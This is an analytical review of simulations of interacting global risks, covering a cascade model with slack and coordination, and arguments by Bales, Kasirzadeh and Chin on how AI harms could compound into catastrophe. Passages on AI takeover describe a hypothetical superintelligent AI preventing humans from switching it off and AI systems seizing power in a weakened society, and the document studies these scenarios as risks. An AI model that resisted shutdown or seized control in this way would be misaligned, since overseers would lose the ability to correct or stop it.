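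The five attributes exclude particular hazards more easily than they exclude governments, because it is hard to think of a national government that does not face several linked, changing uncertainties that it can only partly control. Lounkaew recognises that the concept could be too broad or overlap too much with polycrisis, and offers the simulation as one way to make it specific.

### How failures spread in the simulation

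The simulation is an agent-based model of 800 units, which could be firms, institutions or pieces of infrastructure. Each has links to three others on average, placed at random, and its own breaking point, a random number between 0.18 and 0.42. A working unit fails when

(failed neighbours ÷ all neighbours) + 0.02 ≥ breaking point + slack.

*Slack* represents spare capacity, such as stocks or backup suppliers, and starts at zero. The extra 0.02 applies once at least one neighbour has failed. Lounkaew calls it *transformation* and intends it to represent one uncertainty changing the nature of another, as when a drought becomes a budget problem. In the equation, though, it only makes each unit fail slightly more easily, and all failures are still of the same kind.

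A run begins with the failure of eight random units, or 1% of the total. Failed units do not recover, and the run continues until no more units fail. In 500 runs, 67% of the units failed on average. More than half the system failed in 69% of the runs, while in about 9% the failures stopped near where they started. Few runs ended in the middle, which the average does not show.

Lounkaew measures how disproportionate the cascade is by comparing the actual loss with the 1% loss that an analyst would predict by treating the units as independent. The actual loss is 67 times as large. This ratio shows how far failures spread, but it is not an interaction term. Calculating one would require eight further runs, each starting with one of the failed units.

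### Slack and connections

At the coupling level that produces the largest cascades, adding about 0.06 of slack to every unit cuts the average loss from 67% to about 3%. The reason follows from the rule, and the table shows the chance that a single failed neighbour is enough to make a unit fail.

| Number of neighbours | No slack | Slack of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 72% | 47% |
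| 4 | 38% | 13% |
| 5 | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 3% | 0% |
| 7 or more | 0% | 0% |

If we count only the units that fail as soon as one neighbour does, each initial failure causes roughly ten more without slack and two more with slack. The initial 1% of failures then grows to about 11% without slack and 3% with it. At 3%, the cascade mostly stops, which matches the simulation. At 11%, many units have two failed neighbours, which without slack is enough to make any unit with five or fewer links fail. The failures then spread through most of the system.

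Cascades are largest when units have around three links each. They are smaller when units have very few links, because failures have few paths to spread along, and in denser networks, because one failed neighbour is a small share of a unit's neighbours. With four links on average, the mean loss is about 25%.

The safety of dense networks depends on the rule that units respond to the *share* of their neighbours that have failed. That rule fits a shop that buys the same goods from ten suppliers. But a car factory that needs a different part from each of ten suppliers may have to stop when any one of them fails, so extra suppliers make it more fragile. A government would need to know which kind of dependence it faces before concluding that more links are safer.

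### Coordination and timing

Lounkaew represents coordination as an increase in the breaking points of all surviving units once 10% have failed. A large increase cuts the average loss from 67% to about 10% when each unit has three links, and from 25% to about 7% when each has four. Starting coordination earlier reduces the loss almost in proportion. With an increase of 0.15, the final loss is about 3% if coordination starts when 2% of units have failed, and about 27% if it starts at 30%.

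These figures assume that help arrives at once, works everywhere and reaches every survivor. Under those conditions the cascade will stop soon after coordination begins, so the result is weak evidence of how well real governments coordinate. It does show how much harm a delay would do if they coordinated perfectly.

A second version of the model runs for 40 periods. Failed units have a 60% chance of recovering each period. New shocks grow over time and are larger after a bad period. Lounkaew compares three policies.

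| Policy | Average share of units failed | Average slack |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 94% | 0 |
| Reactive: slack of 0.25 for three periods after 25% of units fail | 44% | 0.22 |
| Anticipatory: slack of 0.06 at all times, and 0.25 after 5% of units fail | 8% | 0.23 |

The reactive and anticipatory policies use nearly the same amount of slack, and Lounkaew concludes that timing accounts for the difference between their results. The averages imply that both policies had the full 0.25 in force in nearly nine periods out of ten, so they differ mainly in when they relax. The anticipatory policy relaxes only when fewer than 5% of units have failed, while the reactive one can drop its protection after three periods even if 20% are still down. The result is useful, but it supports keeping protection in place more than it supports foresight. Keeping the full response on permanently would have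 used 0.25, only slightly more than either policy.

In another experiment, two connected groups of units share a budget large enough for two full responses. With an even split, about 6% of units fail. If one group gets the whole budget, 89% of the other group fails. Because failures spread across the links, 11% of the protected group fails too. The average loss across the two groups is about 50%.

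Lounkaew recommends coordinating protection across both groups, but whether this is the best approach depends on the budget. By the preprint's approximation, containing the shocks requires slack of about 0.2. With half the budget, an even split would give each group only 0.125, and both would probably collapse, while concentrating the budget on one group would save it.

### Whether the interaction is an input or a result

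Both models have interactions built in, but at different levels. Undheim and Ahmad entered the decline of the whole economy, which is what they wanted to explain. Lounkaew entered a rule for single units and used a computer to work out what happens to all 800. The 67% loss and the peak at three links per unit are not written into that rule. They follow from the model's assumptions, but would have been hard to guess.

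A proof of concept can show that a set of mechanisms is *sufficient* to produce a pattern, and it can reveal which assumptions matter most. One of them here is the transformation term. Setting it to zero reduces the average loss from 67% to about 12%, and raising it from 0.02 to 0.04 increases the loss to more than 90%. Nobody has measured this term, so the model cannot predict whether a real system would lose an eighth of its units or nearly all of them.

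Lounkaew argues that it would have been a problem for the framework if the mechanisms had failed to produce large cascades. That was unlikely, because the network scientist Duncan Watts had shown in 2002 that threshold rules of this kind can produce them, and economists later used similar models for banks. The World Economic Forum's risk network passed a harder test. The fitting could have set the influence between risks to zero, and an interaction is evidence about the world only if the data could have shown that it was absent.

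A mechanism that can explain a large loss may also not be the one that caused it. Lounkaew cites the faulty software update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet large American companies lost an estimated $5.4 billion. A 1% failure also leads to a huge loss in the simulation, but these computers crashed from a common trigger, the update, rather than by infecting one another. The losses then spread to the airlines, banks and hospitals that used the computers. Slack would have helped those users, but cutting links between the computers would not have prevented the crash.

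Lounkaew says that the model uses no data and cannot identify the cause of any real event. Researchers could measure the breaking points directly, for example by recording how long factories keep running after a supplier stops deliveries, or how large a loss banks can absorb before depositors leave. They could then put those measurements into the rule and test the predicted cascades against real disruptions.

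## AI as one risk among interacting risks

AI hardly appears in the simulations built so far. The World Economic Forum's 2013 list of 50 risks left it out, the Polycrisis Core Model covers it only as part of information technology, and Undheim and Ahmad set the growth rates in their runaway AI scenario by hand. Most work on AI's place in a polycluster consists of written arguments and expert surveys.

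### A separate risk or a change to other risks

Surveys of global risks usually list AI as a separate risk. MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026* (2026) reprints the summary of the World Economic Forum's latest report, in which "adverse outcomes of AI" ranks 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. *Global Risk*, a project of the Federation of American Scientists, instead examines what happens when people build AI into existing dangers such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cyber warfare.

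A risk network could represent AI as a separate risk, by adding a node with its own chance of becoming active, or as part of other risks, by changing numbers already in the model. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Faster systems leave less time for human judgement, and commanders may follow a recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis.

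Suppose two nuclear powers have a serious crisis in 10% of years, and a false warning of attack occurs in 5% of those crises. If officers have time to recognise 99% of false warnings, a false warning leads to a launch about once in 20,000 years. If faster AI systems leave them time to recognise only 90%, it happens about once in 2,000 years. Crises and false warnings are no more common than before, but the combination is ten times as likely to end in war. A modeller who added AI as a separate risk, but didn't change how crises and false warnings interact, would miss this effect.

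### Bales's argument from AI harms to catastrophe

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the most direct argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through interacting harms. Such a catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Bales compares his approach to the way NASA studies how a space mission could fail, looking for failures plausible enough to prepare for.

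Bales assumes a fairly familiar world in which AI becomes much more capable and widespread, but many governments and companies still share power, change is slow enough for people to respond, and no AI system pursues its goals without limit. These assumptions rule out the usual story of a sudden AI takeover. He then adds three premises, which he calls harms, interaction and catastrophe.

The harms premise is that AI will cause several kinds of damage. Hostile groups could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance or biological weapons. Faulty systems could shut down hospitals or power grids. Automation could lower wages, raise unemployment and concentrate wealth among the owners of capital and in the few countries that lead in AI. For a sense of scale, Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

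The number of harms depends on how one divides them. Bales points out that someone could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms, so he asks only that the division be natural and useful. The same problem arises in the 2075 model, where the war scenario could have been counted as four catastrophes.

This is the best supported of the premises, but Bales deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI. For instance, AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack. The omission is reasonable when the aim is to explore how things could go badly wrong, but it means the argument cannot show whether AI would do more harm than good in any of these areas.

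### How AI harms could weaken society

The interaction premise is that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. Some pairs could compound directly. For example, a cyberattack might release the knowledge needed to build a weapon, and people alienated by inequality might be easier to deceive. Bales relies more on a general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest, and he describes four ways this could happen.

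Bales takes the account of a broken social contract from the work of Peter Turchin and of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In this account, rising inequality pushes more people to compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from a public that feels left behind, and the conflict weakens the state.

Governments that are busy responding to attacks and accidents have less time and money for anything else. At the peaks of the COVID-19 pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity to spare. A series of disasters can also wear people out so much that they stop using the resources they still have.

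Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities. If AI makes them richer while protecting them from its effects, they will have the least reason to act, even though they have the most power to do so.

*Poor information.* Disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong, let alone on a remedy.

These effects resemble the two shocks in the backlog example because AI-enabled attacks would create more problems, while a weakened state would solve fewer of them. A state with twice the spare capacity would have coped with both shocks. Bales has no estimate of how much spare capacity real governments have, so he explains how AI harms could compound but does not establish that they would.

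He also describes a feedback loop, one of the Cascade Institute's three causal pathways. Disinformation makes society work less well, which raises unemployment. Unemployment alienates people and makes them more open to disinformation. Bales is most worried about loops that weaken slowly or not at all. If each round adds half as much harm as the one before, the total is twice the original harm. If each round adds 90% as much, the total is ten times the original, and at 100% it grows without limit. Nobody has measured this percentage for disinformation.

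Some interactions would reduce harm. A dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that also prevents other harms, and governments that use AI well might become more capable. Bales mentions both possibilities and sets them aside, because he expects harmful interactions to dominate in the worst cases. A simulation would have to include both harmful and beneficial interactions, since the net result depends on their relative strength.

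### Three routes to an existential catastrophe

Bales's last premise is that the interacting harms will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He gives three main routes.

*Extreme power concentration* begins when a few people, companies or countries gain most of the benefits of AI. They use this advantage to gain more power, and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it. A divided and badly informed society cannot stop them. This could lead to a totalitarian state that lasts a very long time.

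In *systemic disempowerment*, which Bales also calls systemic control loss, organisations that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, until AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society. This can happen without a dictator. Many of those systems serve one group's narrow interests, or pursue something easy to measure, such as GDP, instead of human well-being. People may notice that life is getting worse but be unable to stop using AI without falling behind their rivals.

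*AI takeover* becomes easier in a society already in this condition. If people have given AI systems a lot of power, those systems need less ability to seize the rest, and a weakened society is less likely to notice or resist. Bales claims only that a polycrisis makes takeover more plausible, and does not offer this as an independent argument for it.

The second and third premises seem to conflict, because the harms interact by weakening states, but a lasting dictatorship requires a very strong one. Bales answers that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state until a coup replaces its government with a more powerful one. Both are possible, but each requires something else to go wrong.

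Bales gives no probability for such a catastrophe. He says he has shown only that it is plausible enough to study further, not that it is more likely than not. A conclusion that depends on several plausible premises can still be unlikely. If someone thinks the harms have an 80% chance of occurring, a 50% chance of interacting strongly if they occur, and a 10% chance of causing existential catastrophe if they interact strongly, the combined probability is 4%. Lowering the last figure to 1% reduces it to 0.4%. Reasonable people could disagree by much more than a factor of ten about that last figure, so the argument is a better reason for further research than for any estimate of the danger.

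### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the more familiar *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

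| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Course | Accelerates with nothing to counteract it | Builds up over time, with partial recoveries, until a trigger |

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to divide the process into four stages. It starts with a *perturbation*, such as a fault in one AI model. The effects then *spread* to other systems that depend on it. They *compound* when those systems build on the faulty output, or when the effects return to their source and worsen the original fault. Finally, the whole network passes a threshold and makes a sudden *transition* to a different state.

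She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on how to respond. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

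In the Cascade Institute's terms, the cyberattack is a trigger and the earlier problems are stresses. Kasirzadeh chose the events to illustrate her hypothesis, so the story is more useful for showing how the stages connect than for judging how likely they are.

She leaves out detailed mathematics, including catastrophe theory, which describes how gradual changes can cause sudden jumps. The theory would suit the subject, but she considers it too technical for the paper. She also leaves system dynamics simulations to later work.

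Researchers would need to measure both how fast AI disruptions reduce a society's resilience and how fast repairs restore it. Suppose a society can withstand a shock of up to 100 units, AI disruptions reduce this resilience by 5 units a year, and repairs restore 3. After 20 years, resilience falls to 60, so a shock of 70 that the society could once have survived now causes a collapse. If repairs restored 5 units a year, resilience would stay at 100.

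The decline compounds if a weaker society also repairs itself more slowly. If society restores 3% of its remaining resilience each year, resilience falls to 60 after about 16 years instead of 20, and to zero after 31 years instead of 50. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on whether repair keeps pace with damage, not just on whether AI causes many harms.

### Pathways mapped one at a time

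Mapping individual causal chains could be a first step towards such a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps them for six risks, describing each as a hazard, an event and a consequence.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | An AI model with relevant capabilities | Release of a dangerous agent | Mass injury and death |
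| Cyber offence | An AI model that can carry out attacks | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure, disrupted supplies, more international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes biological weapons and drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI replaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
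| Geopolitical risk | Tension between states, caused by an AI race | Almost any incident | War |

Chin also draws a flowchart for each risk and marks where people could intervene. For biological weapons, developers could limit what an AI tool can do, and governments could prepare for a pandemic. For gradual loss of control, limiting the AI is harder because people want capable systems. Most of the measures therefore come later in the flowchart and concern workers' livelihoods and how society adopts AI.

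Chin uses the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a historical parallel for gradual loss of control. Trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. The crash took minutes but followed a years-long move to automated trading, which supports the idea that slow changes can make a sudden failure possible. The crash is a poor parallel for an irreversible failure, however, because prices recovered within half an hour.

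Chin analyses the six risks independently and assigns no probability or severity to any of them. He acknowledges that real risks are more connected and mentions a polycrisis in which an AI race helps lead an authoritarian government to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. The table suggests some of the missing links. A cyberattack can increase international conflict, the hazard in the last row, and fear of war can make countries race to build more capable AI, the hazard in several other rows. Joining the six flowcharts this way would turn them into a network, but a modeller would still need to assign a strength to each link.

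### Whether a single decisive event is the main danger

The best argument for concentrating on a decisive event is that people can recover from most other disasters. Civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction. But a superintelligent AI with harmful goals would have a reason to prevent recovery, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, goes further and defines an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event".

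A definition cannot show which route is more likely, but the point about recovery is serious. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected than any past civilisation, and cites the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. This connectedness makes a worldwide collapse more credible than it would have been a thousand years ago, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent, and the pandemic did not cause a collapse.

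Bales's stronger reply is that extreme power concentration could last because the people who benefit would have the means to prevent change, and that systemic disempowerment could last because no group could abandon AI without losing to its competitors. These obstacles would actively prevent recovery, as a hostile superintelligence would, although nobody can be sure that they would do so forever.

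The two kinds of risk also affect each other. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of success in a healthy society and a 5% chance in a weakened one, and society has a 30% chance of being weakened when the attempt occurs. The attempt's chance of success is then 2.2% (70% of 1% plus 30% of 5%). Although every successful takeover is a decisive event, more than half of the risk comes from the possibility that society is already weakened.

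This assumes that a healthy society could resist more effectively. If a superintelligence had the same 5% chance of success in any society, earlier harms would make no difference, and it would make more sense to concentrate on the AI itself. The condition of society could matter a great deal if the system were less capable and needed money, allies or access to weapons. Much of the disagreement between the two views is therefore about how capable the first dangerous AI systems would be compared with the people opposing them.

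Kasirzadeh proposes international control of advanced AI development to address decisive risks, and a network of bodies to monitor different sectors for accumulative ones. Those bodies would share data, much as financial regulators do when they look for systemic risk.

### What experts judged in 2026

Three expert studies published in 2026 cover AI and other global risks. They address different questions, which limits their use in a model of how these risks interact.

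| | Delphi study of AI risks | Horizon scan | United Nations survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 24 AI risks | 15 emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe | 28 global risks |
| Main judgement | Probability of each level of harm by 2030 | A score for each issue | Importance, timing and readiness |
| Interactions | Not estimated | Issues linked through shared categories | Links between risks |

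The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for its 2026 *Global Risk Report*. Concern about AI and the concentration of power had risen sharply since the previous survey in 2024. Respondents also thought international institutions were poorly prepared. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI and other frontier technologies ranked 24th out of 28 for preparedness, and technology-driven power concentration 22nd.

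This survey did ask about interactions, and respondents identified 705 connections, the strongest between geopolitical tension and large-scale war, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026). But 28 risks form only 378 pairs, so the survey presumably counted each direction separately, which gives 756 possible connections. Respondents identified 93% of these. When nearly all the risks are connected, a modeller learns very little from knowing that a link exists, and the result depends on how strong the links are.

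Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) lists disinformation and the breakdown of the rule of law among the most interconnected threats. AI can contribute to both, so some of its influence may be counted under those threats. The article also quotes the UN report's caution that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk". For example, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect much of humanity within a year, but this figure is not an estimate of the probability of such a war.

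The horizon scan, published in the journal *One Earth*, was meant to find emerging or neglected issues that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that kills a quarter of humanity. Cremades (2026), one of its 30 authors, reports that five of the 15 issues centre on AI. The integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems came first, AI in bioengineering arms races eighth, "collapse of the truth in the age of AI" ninth, and autonomous weapons without adequate oversight fourteenth.

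The group deliberately looked for neglected issues in its scan, so these ranks do not compare the chances of different catastrophes. It also did the work in 2024, before many recent developments in AI. It judged each issue separately, then linked the issues through categories such as food security. Such a link means only that two issues concern the same system, not that one causes the other or that they would do more harm together.

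The second-ranked issue, weak state capacity, is more directly relevant to how risks interact. Cremades argues that weak institutions make every other risk worse, and Bales's argument relies mainly on the same mechanism. Because they agree on this, state capacity is a good candidate for a simulation, but the scan includes no estimate of how much worse each risk would become.

### Why the probabilities cannot be added

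*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives experts' probabilities for how much harm would come from each of 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository. The 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds, see one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

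The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments continued as before. They also considered a world with practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practices continue | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|
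| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. This is far less severe than the existential catastrophes that Bales and Kasirzadeh discuss. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and estimated the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. They also warn that AI risk specialists may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

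If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are correlated. It is 85% if they are independent and only 10% if they always occur together. Adding the probabilities would make no sense, because they total 180%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, but they say that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

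The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two risks in the table. The chance that at least one of these two risks causes a catastrophe depends on how much they overlap.

| Relationship between the first two risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every weapons catastrophe also counts as a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe | 21.5% |
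| The two are independent | 38.0% |
| The two never occur together | 42.5% |

Competition differs because it mostly does harm by causing other risks. A company in a race may release an unsafe system, which someone then uses for a cyberattack. Adding the probability for competition to the one for cyberattacks would count that disaster twice. The five probabilities also come from different groups of 34 to 163 experts, so even the range in the last table is approximate.

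Even if we knew the chance of at least one catastrophe, we would not know whether the harms compound. A future survey could ask how likely each risk would be if another had already occurred. With 24 risks, this would take 552 questions, because each pair needs a question in each direction. Asking about the combined damage from each pair would take another 276 questions, and there are 2,024 possible sets of three risks.

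## What the models share, and their limits for decisions about AI

None of the seven main simulations of interacting risks has a setting for the pace of AI, so governments and companies deciding how fast AI should advance cannot get an answer directly from them. Whether the models can help in other ways depends on where their numbers come from.

| Simulation | What is measured | What is judged or assumed | How the links are set | Validation | AI |
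|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World3 | Population, food and industry, 1900–1970 | Harm from pollution, total resources, future technology | Equations, some based on data and some guessed | Growth to 2000 matches fairly well, decline untested | Absent |
| World Economic Forum risk network | Months in which each risk was active | Likelihood scores, rules for coding events | Experts name the pairs, and one common strength comes from fitting | Links improve the fit, but no test on later events | Absent from the 2013 list |
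| Tipping elements | Past climates, recent ice loss | Thresholds, in part | An expert survey and a scale the modellers chose | None for cascades | Absent |
| Food trade | Harvests and trade in 2022 | Exports fall in proportion to yields | Recorded trade flows | No past shock was large enough | Absent |
| Polycrisis Core Model | Nothing directly | All 1,832 scores | Scores from a small team | Comparison with an AI model's scores, but not with events | Part of information technology |
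| 2075 cascading risks | Past growth of most indicators | Size and date of every shock | Growth rates and a multiplier chosen by hand | None | One of five scenarios |
| Polyuncertainty | Nothing | Breaking points, slack, recovery | A random network with one failure rule | None | Absent |

The best-measured links are in the food trade model, and they do not involve AI. The 2075 model's links to AI are guesses. This is hard to avoid, because grain shipments are recorded every year, but advanced AI has never caused a global catastrophe that modellers could use as data.

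### Agreement that comes from the equations

Whether a model shows harm compounding depends mostly on the type of arithmetic it uses, so the number of models that show it is weak evidence. Addition rules out excess harm in the risk network and the Core Model, while thresholds allow it in the tipping and polyuncertainty models. The 2075 modellers imposed excess harm, and measuring losses as a share of imports almost excludes it from the food trade model.

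Liu and Renn (2025), in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, report a consensus that systemic risks involve effects disproportionate to their causes, unpredictable tipping points, and hysteresis, meaning that removing the cause does not undo the change. Of the seven simulations, only the tipping model clearly has all three features. Its modellers chose the thresholds, so these are unpredictable only in the sense that nobody knows the true values. In the risk network, every crisis eventually ends by itself, so the model cannot be used to study whether AI could cause permanent harm.

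The most important factors also differ between models. They are resources and pollution in World3, income disparity in the risk network, and democracy in the Core Model. A factor can only rank as important in a model that includes it, so these results don't really contradict one another, and averaging them would make no sense.

In models with quite different equations, the effect of a shock depends on how close the system already is to its limit. A small push from a neighbouring system tips an ice sheet that is near its threshold, and a little slack stops most cascades in the polyuncertainty model. This shared result is useful because it does not depend on the exact numbers, but it does depend on the existence of a limit, which the modellers assumed in each case.

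Most of the models also leave out how people would respond. That is acceptable for some purposes, but a decision about the pace of AI is itself a human response, so these models leave out the one thing the decision-maker controls.

### An illustration: how fast should AI advance?

In 2026 the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic called for the technology to slow down, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). To judge such a proposal, we need to know how AI changes other risks as well as how dangerous it is in itself. The smallest model that includes both is

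yearly risk = a·s + b·(1 − k·s + c·s).

Here *s* is the speed of AI development, where *s* = 1 is the present pace. The yearly chance that AI itself causes a global catastrophe at that pace is *a*, and the yearly chance of one from all other causes if AI did not advance at all is *b*. AI reduces those other risks by a share *k*, for example by speeding up vaccine research, and increases them by a share *c*, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

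All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Let a = 0.2%, b = 0.5% and k = 0.6.

| Speed of AI | AI's own risk | Total risk if c = 0.1 | Total risk if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present pace | 0.10% | 0.475% | 0.55% |
| Present pace | 0.20% | 0.450% | 0.60% |
| One and a half times the present pace | 0.30% | 0.425% | 0.65% |

In this example, faster AI lowers the total risk if c is below 0.2 and raises it if c is above 0.2. In general, speeding up helps only if k − c is greater than a/b. Two people could agree on how dangerous AI is, how dangerous everything else is and how much good AI does, yet reach opposite conclusions about speeding up AI because they disagree about c.

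They may disagree about a, however, which could matter more. With the other numbers unchanged, changing c from 0.1 to 0.4 changes the decision only if a is between 0.1% and 0.25%. Faster AI lowers the total risk for both values of c if a is below that range, and raises it for both if a is above it. Published estimates of AI risk differ by far more than the factor of 2.5 between those limits, so many disputes about the pace of AI are probably disputes about a.

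The formula is much too simple in other ways. At twice the present pace with c = 0.1, AI would remove every other risk, which is absurd, so the straight lines can hold only over a limited range. The formula also gives risk per year rather than total risk. If the danger comes from passing through certain levels of capability, however long that takes, halving the pace halves AI's yearly risk but doubles the number of years. The total risk from AI then stays the same unless people use the extra time to make the systems safer. Anyone arguing for slowing down therefore needs to explain what people would do with that time.

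### What data could separate the two cases

Counting catastrophes would take too long to settle the value of c. At the present pace, the chance of 50 years without one is 80% if c is 0.1 and 74% if c is 0.4, so such a period would be only 1.08 times as likely with the lower value. Researchers would need roughly 10,000 years of records to tell the two values apart reliably.

Even those records would show only the difference between k and c, because k and c appear in the formula only as that difference. It was also hard to separate risks that start by themselves from risks that other risks set off in the risk network. A large benefit and a large harm from AI could nearly cancel, making AI look as if it had little effect on other risks. The best policy would be quite different from the one for an AI that really had little effect, because a government could gain a lot by reducing the harm alone.

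Researchers can learn more by measuring the steps that lead to a catastrophe. In an exercise, officers could try to recognise false warnings of attack with and without an AI system, which would show how much the system changes the risk of accidental war. For cyberattacks, researchers could track how quickly attackers exploit newly discovered faults and how quickly defenders repair them, before and after each new AI model is released. For pandemics, they could compare how well volunteers perform harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI help, and measure whether AI helps health agencies detect outbreaks sooner. Such studies would help researchers estimate both k and c for each risk separately.

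This detail could change the decision. Suppose the 0.5% consists of 0.2% from nuclear war, 0.2% from pandemics and 0.1% from other causes, and AI raises these risks by 80%, 10% and 20% respectively. The weighted average increase is then c = 0.4, mostly from nuclear war. If governments removed that effect by keeping AI out of nuclear command, c would fall to 0.08, and faster AI would lower the total risk instead of raising it. In this example, a rule about one use of AI would reduce risk more than a change of pace would.

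The measurements would still come from exercises and small incidents. As with World3, a good fit in ordinary conditions is weak evidence of a good fit in extreme ones. Officers who handle a false alarm well in training may do worse in a real crisis. The studies could probably rule out some extreme values of c. Decision-makers would want more than that, but none of the seven simulations provides as much.

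### The effect of an uncertain growth rate

AI is changing quickly, so even good measurements would soon be out of date. The best-known measure of its progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model would succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

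In January 2026, METR (2026) published a table in which the doubling time depends on where the trend begins. In its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results from a new evaluation that November. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The last column extends each trend for three years from a 40-hour task, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

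| Basis of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Task length after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 table, since 2019 | 196 days | 48-fold | 1 working year |
| January 2026 table, since 2023 | 131 days | About 330-fold | 7 working years |
| January 2026 table, since 2024 | 89 days | About 5,000-fold | 100 working years |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | About 1,000-fold | 20 working years |

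The slowest and fastest trends come from the same table and differ by a factor of about 100 after three years. The newest figure lies between them. All four are projections rather than forecasts.

The projection also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises the three-year projection from about 100-fold to 330-fold. The two estimates did not use exactly the same models, so the tasks may not explain all of the change. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. At one doubling every four months, that range represents 15 months of progress.

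The evidence that AI progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any exact rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Most simulations of interacting risks have had no such validation, although this test covers only the short history of AI progress.

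Performance on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the answers. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with records of real work inside AI companies. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

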